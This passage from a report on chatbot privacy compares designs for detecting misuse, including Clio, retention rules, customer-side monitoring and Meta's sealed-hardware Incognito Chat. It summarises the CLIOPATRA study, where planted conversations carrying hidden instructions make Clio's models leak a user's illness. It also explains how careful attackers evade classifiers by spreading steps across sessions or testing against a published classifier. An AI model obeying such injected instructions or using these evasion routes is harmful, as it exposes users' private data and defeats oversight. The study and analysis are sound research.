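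The Florida arrest in September would be a clearer test, because Anthropic reported the user and the sheriff's office publicized the case. It may have persuaded some Claude users that they could not treat a chatbot as a diary. They most likely became more careful about what they typed, which download figures would not show. Researchers could compare Florida, where local news coverage was presumably heaviest, with other states, but they would need Anthropic's data.

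### Is it easier to leave than it was in 2013?

A chatbot user can switch in minutes, which few cloud customers could do in 2013. In early 2026, Claude had a new feature for importing information another chatbot had stored about the user, which removed one reason to stay with the other chatbot. Old conversations and habits still discourage people from switching, but much less than a company's databases discourage it from leaving its cloud provider.

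Switching providers takes more work for businesses. A firm that uses a model through an API may be able to redirect its requests to another model fairly quickly, but it must then test whether its prompts still work and negotiate a new contract. If it has customized the model or built products around it, leaving can take far longer. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies would need years to remove the Chinese models they had adopted.

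Large businesses can also bargain instead of leaving. In S&P Global's research, 40% of multinational companies used contracts to limit how much data their suppliers could collect and train on, compared with 27% of local and national firms. Complaints from business customers helped persuade Anthropic to develop an alternative to its 30-day retention rule. Individual users rarely have such influence, so they can mostly only leave or say less.

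The alternatives are also better than they were in 2013. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month lag may hardly matter for summarizing a contract or discussing a medical result.

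Most people still can't run an open-weight model privately. S&P Global notes that it takes technical skill that many consumers lack, and the strongest open models generally need more powerful hardware than a home computer has. Smaller ones run on a good laptop but give worse answers. So many people who want an open-weight model will use it through someone else's service, which can receive legal demands.

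| Where a ChatGPT user goes | Who receives the prompts | Whose legal demands are the main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | The United States |
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek | China |
| A Chinese open-weight model on a US cloud service | The cloud company | The United States |
| The same model on the user's own computer | Nobody else | The user's own country, if police search the computer |
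| Mistral's chat service | Mistral and any company that hosts its data | France, and the United States if an American company controls the data |

Who runs a model matters more for privacy than which country it comes from. Adoption figures that combine downloaded Chinese models with Chinese chatbot apps would be misleading, because someone who runs a model offline may have chosen it to avoid surveillance, while an app user has only switched which government might access their data.

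### Why companies choose Chinese models

US businesses choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well, according to a report by House committee chairs covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The growing use of these models in the United States is therefore not necessarily a sign that customers distrust OpenAI and Anthropic.

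The chairs regard the trend as a security risk and want to limit it, so they had no obvious reason to play down distrust of American providers. But their report is not a survey of buyers, and a company's reasons can overlap. A company may like customizing a model partly because it can then keep its data on its own servers. It may also attribute that choice to cost, which is easier to defend to shareholders than a fear of US intelligence agencies.

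European providers are growing, but their sales figures also don't show why customers choose them. A French company might choose Mistral because of US surveillance law, its price, its support in French or the fear that Washington could cut off American services.

No published procurement survey appears to cover which of these reasons decided AI customers' last purchase. A useful one would also cover whether employers had told staff to keep certain subjects out of the chatbot, since a company can renew its contract and still forbid its lawyers to use the product for confidential work.

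## Can misuse be detected without letting the provider read conversations?

Providers can detect some misuse without reading conversations. Several designs let software look for misuse while limiting what a provider's staff, a court or an intelligence agency can see. These designs work best when the misuse is visible in one conversation or in thousands of similar ones, and worst against a careful person who spreads a plan over many sessions.

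### Clio: groups instead of conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
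3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

An analyst might see that many people want help with résumés without seeing any individual's résumé. The team estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

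To test Clio's accuracy, the team invented 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. For conversations on 18 harmful or unethical topics, its accuracy was 84%. Neither figure measures how much misuse Clio catches.

The team also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A language model graded the results, though it had scored 98% on a difficult test set.

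Clio is good at finding mistakes in other monitoring systems. It showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic could fix such errors without knowing who had written the conversations.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to particular users' accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so staff had to examine the individual accounts before removing them for coordinated abuse.

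Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, such as one person planning an attack, because it looks for patterns across groups of conversations.

### An attack on the group descriptions

Minimum group sizes protect people only if the other members of the group are real. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by filling a group with fake conversations.

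Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and an attacker knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms. The attacker submits 49 fake conversations that mention both, with hidden instructions telling Clio's models to reveal her illness. If Clio groups the woman's own conversation with these, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description that may name her illness.

The attack extracted the illness from up to 65% of the target conversations, which were invented medical chats, and its answers were almost always right. It succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

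The risk became more practical in August 2026, when Anthropic let outside researchers run studies with Clio and published some of the group descriptions. It reported that outside testers had been "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not account for outsiders who plant conversations. They accept that an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations in the real system, but note that Anthropic has accused malicious users of activity on that scale.

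### Keeping a score instead of the text

A provider can also scan each conversation as it happens, delete the text and keep only a flag or score. A thief or a court could then obtain only the flag or score. But a reviewer could not check it against the text, and most flags for rare crimes are false. A user who appealed would have to supply the conversation.

Classifier scores can reveal some patterns across sessions. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary conversations and 20% of conversations that contain a single step of an attack. The provider raises an alarm when a user gets at least three flags in 30 conversations.

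| User | Chance of a flag per conversation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1% | 0.3% |
| Attacker whose steps look slightly suspicious | 20% | 96% |
| Security professional whose work looks the same | 20% | 96% |
| Attacker whose steps look ordinary | 1% | 0.3% |

Counting each user's flags would catch clumsy attackers but miss careful ones, and the provider would need more information to clear security professionals flagged for legitimate work. Even if only 0.3% of ordinary users were flagged, that would be about 300,000 people in every 100 million. The *Magnet* experiment suggests that a short note on what each user obtained would work better than a score alone, but the note would also reveal more about the user.

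### Deleting most conversations quickly

Many providers delete ordinary logs after a fixed period and keep flagged conversations longer. Deleting ordinary logs sooner would reduce the number of conversations that could be obtained through a legal demand. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, it holds 3 billion at any time under a 30-day rule, but 300 million under a three-day rule.

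If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations and the provider keeps each of them for two years, the provider will end up holding about 73 million harmless conversations. A provider that wants to protect privacy therefore has to reduce false positives or delete flagged text soon after a reviewer clears it.

Quick deletion makes investigations harder. If Anthropic had kept logs for only three days, it would have lost evidence of anything the Chinese espionage group did earlier that its classifiers had not flagged. Court orders also override deletion rules, as happened to ChatGPT users in 2025.

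### Monitoring by the customer or a third party

Business customers can control access to the logs themselves. In Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems compare related exchanges. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and uses these to decide whether to act. To appeal, a customer can choose to share the conversation.

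A hospital is more likely than OpenAI to know whether a question about lethal doses came from a toxicologist. If the hospital held the text instead of OpenAI, it would also know about most legal demands for it, because the authorities would have to request it from the hospital. But the employee who typed the question might dislike this arrangement, because their employer could read what they wrote.

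This arrangement works poorly when the customer is the one misusing the model. The studio behind the dating apps that Anthropic banned would have been very unlikely to report itself. OpenAI could still close such an account based on an alert, but it would have no text to help it investigate or warn victims. The system is also only for businesses, and Axios reported that it does not cover OpenAI's consumer plans, including paid ones.

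An independent organization could hold the logs instead of the provider. Alternatively, it could hold one of two keys needed to open them, so that neither it nor the provider could read them alone. No large chatbot provider appears to do either. The organization would need expert reviewers, and it would become another target for hackers and courts.

In all these arrangements, the scanning software has to read the text, so someone has to trust that it sends out only the alert. Confidential computing offers a way to check that it does.

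### How sealed hardware works

On 13 May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for its Meta AI chatbot on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that nobody can read these conversations, "not even Meta". By contrast, OpenAI's PIN lock for ChatGPT chats did not change how the company stores them or uses them for training, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026).

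Incognito Chat runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine. The server's operating system and Meta's administrators should not be able to see inside. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, and Meta (2025), in an earlier account of the technology, describe the process:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
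2. It connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. Fastly can see the user's internet address but not the message. Meta receives the encrypted message but not the address.
3. The server's hardware sends the phone a signed fingerprint of the software inside the sealed area. This step is called remote attestation.
4. The phone looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. If it isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
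5. If it is there, the phone and the sealed area agree on a temporary key, and the phone sends the encrypted prompt.
6. The model decrypts the prompt, answers it and encrypts the reply. The sealed area then erases the conversation from its memory.

Apple announced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. An iPhone uses it for AI tasks too demanding for the phone itself, and sends data only to servers running software that Apple has published for inspection. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in sealed hardware for features on its Pixel phones. Meta applied the idea to whole conversations with a chatbot.

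*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a pilot of private inference with a small group of business customers in November.

### What users still have to trust

In ordinary encrypted messaging, only the people in the conversation have the keys, but with Incognito Chat, a machine in Meta's data centre also has one for a short time. Users have to trust the chip makers AMD and Nvidia, the software in the sealed area, and the WhatsApp app, which performs the check and is also written by Meta. They also have to trust Fastly not to help Meta match addresses to messages.

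Outside experts have examined parts of the system. Christakis and Swire report that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One could have let someone who controlled the server read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, confirmed from the source code that the message-summary feature, which uses the same technology, did not keep messages.

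These audits make Meta's promise much more believable than a privacy policy alone, but new attacks keep appearing. Researchers have broken into sealed hardware by attaching a device between the processor and its memory. This attack requires physical access to the server, which Meta has. Meta acknowledges this risk and says its anonymous routing makes it hard to send a chosen user's messages to a compromised machine.

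Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, says the system is still only partly transparent. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, question whether sealed servers solve the problem and are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

### Could the sealed hardware report serious cases?

Misuse monitoring already happens inside Meta's sealed area, without revealing to Meta what people type. The model can refuse a request, and classifiers can block one that the model would have answered. If someone repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards, the system can temporarily block them.

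A provider could add a release channel, so that a classifier inside the sealed area would send a conversation to a human reviewer if it found strong signs of, for example, a planned massacre, and would erase all the others. OpenAI has described a similar goal for ChatGPT: keeping conversations private even from its employees, with exceptions for the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life or a massive cyberattack.

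A release channel could greatly improve privacy. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, two automated checks flagged 81 real plans and about 1,000 harmless conversations. With a release channel, the provider could read only those.

But the provider would hold readable copies of whatever came through the channel, and police could obtain them with a warrant. To be useful in an emergency, the channel would also have to identify the user, which Meta's anonymous routing is meant to prevent.

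A government could also try to expand what the system reports. The list might start with mass murder, then grow to include drug dealing and, in some countries, criticism of the ruling party. The company would only have to change a threshold or a list of categories. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other images, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

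US law is unsettled on whether a court could order such a change. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on it.

The public software log offers some protection, because a secretly altered classifier would have a different fingerprint. But a classifier may consist of billions of numbers, and companies update their classifiers often, so outside researchers could see that Meta had changed one without easily discovering what it now reported. Publishing the classifier also helps attackers, who could run it on their own computers and rewrite a request until it passed.

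A provider could reduce these risks by building a limit into the published software, such as no more than one release per 50,000 conversations. The limit would prevent mass collection even if someone changed the categories. De Mello Barreto proposes that monitoring laws ban handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, and companies could adopt the same ban.

### Models on the device and computing on encrypted data

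A model that runs on the user's phone or laptop sends no prompts to a provider. The main drawback is that the model is weaker, because a phone has limited memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes about 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes.

The provider also loses almost all ability to monitor. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user with a copy of the parameters can often undo that training. Software on the device could report serious cases, but it would have the same weaknesses as a release channel in sealed hardware, and the device's owner might be able to switch it off.

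Homomorphic encryption would allow a large model on a server to work on text that the server cannot read. For example, a user could encrypt the numbers 3 and 5, and the server could add them and return an encrypted 8 without decrypting any of the three numbers. A language model is a long series of such calculations, so in principle it could answer an encrypted prompt.

Calculations on encrypted data have typically been at least thousands of times slower than the same calculations on unencrypted data. If the slowdown were 10,000-fold, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take more than a day. Companies are working on faster methods, but no major chatbot does its calculations on encrypted data.

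Even fast homomorphic encryption would not solve the monitoring problem. The server could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user would have the key.

### Privacy against the power to step in

According to Christakis, the benefit of sealed designs is that a conversation the provider can't read is difficult to refer to the police, obtain with a warrant, demand in a lawsuit or steal. This protects everyone, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. It also protects people abroad from secret US directives better than a company promise can, although the authorities could still search their phones.

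The earlier police cases show what providers would miss if they couldn't read conversations. If the woman arrested in Florida had typed her alleged threats into a sealed chatbot, it might have refused to help or suggested a crisis line, but no employee would have seen the messages. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff would not have seen the conversations they urged their leaders to report.

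Christakis and Swire point out that police have many other sources of evidence, such as location records, device data and cloud backups. This is a good argument when police are investigating a known suspect, but it is weaker for threats, because a referral from a provider can alert police to someone they had no reason to investigate.

Sealing conversations also protects the company, because many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew. Christakis and Swire expect accountability to shift to the design stage, when the company trains the model and sets the classifiers' thresholds. Victims' lawyers could still argue that a company should have known its product was dangerous.

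Barczentewicz thinks Meta was right to give up safety work that relies on human reviewers. The argument is strongest for WhatsApp, where Meta had already promised users that it could not read their messages. Meta does not extend that privacy to all its services. On 8 May 2026, five days before launching Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages.

### Why many sessions are the hardest case

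Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An IT worker might ask either question, but together they may suggest a break-in.

To connect the two conversations, a monitor needs a record of the first and a way to tell that both came from the same person. Incognito Chat by design erases each conversation and hides the user's identity, so the classifier has neither. These features protect users from profiling, but they also keep the classifier from detecting slow attacks spread across conversations.

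A sealed system could keep encrypted notes on each user that only the sealed software could open. The monitor would regain some memory of earlier sessions, but the notes would have to be stored between sessions, and hackers and governments could try to obtain them. Christakis and Swire regard such private memory as an open question. It would also do little to catch someone who used several accounts or split the work between two providers.

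OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the day after Meta's launch, describes updates that help ChatGPT detect subtle signs of danger as they develop over time. A chatbot that keeps nothing from past conversations can detect such signs only within a single conversation.

### Logs only for the most dangerous abilities

A provider could offer sealed or unlogged conversations for most purposes and require logs only for abilities that could cause exceptional harm. Anthropic and Google already do something similar, with retention rules that differ by model. Anthropic admitted in a risk report that its rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

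Logging conversations based on which model a customer uses is simple, and customers know the rule in advance. But a lawyer who uses the best model to check a contract would have that conversation logged too. Logging based on subject would be more precise. A sealed chatbot could help with contracts and medical questions but require users to switch to a logged service for advanced work on viruses or hacking. A classifier would have to recognize those requests, and an attacker could do the harmless-looking parts of the work in the sealed service.

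The list of logged abilities should also change over time, because open-weight models keep catching up. Once anyone can download a model with a given ability, logging use of that ability at one company protects the public much less, though that company's customers still lose some privacy.

Logging by ability makes the most sense for biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not suit romance scams or threats of violence, which don't require an advanced model. To detect those, a company has to monitor ordinary conversations too.

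The table compares the designs, assuming that each works as intended.

| Design | Who can read the text | What a legal demand to the provider could obtain | Misuse it can catch | Misuse it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio with its privacy protections on | A few authorized staff | Any conversations still stored | Widespread patterns | Individual users |
| Scan and keep only a score | Nobody after the scan | Scores and account data | Openly harmful requests; repeated flags | Attacks whose steps look ordinary |
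| Short retention, longer for flagged chats | The provider's reviewers | Recent and flagged conversations | Campaigns that fit within the storage period | Slow campaigns that raise no early flag |
| Monitoring by the customer | The customer | Alerts and account data | Misuse by employees or thieves with stolen passwords | Misuse by the customer itself |
| Sealed hardware | Only the user | Little beyond the fact that someone used the service | Requests that the model or a classifier blocks | Threats that need a human response; attacks over many sessions |
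| Sealed hardware with a release channel | The user, and reviewers for released chats | Released conversations | Serious danger within one conversation | Attacks over many sessions |
| Model on the user's device | Only the user | No conversations | Requests that the model refuses | Almost everything else |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only the user | Text that the provider cannot decrypt | Requests that the model refuses | Almost everything else |
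| Logs only for dangerous abilities | Reviewers, for logged use | Logged conversations | Long campaigns that need the best models | Violence and fraud planned with ordinary models |
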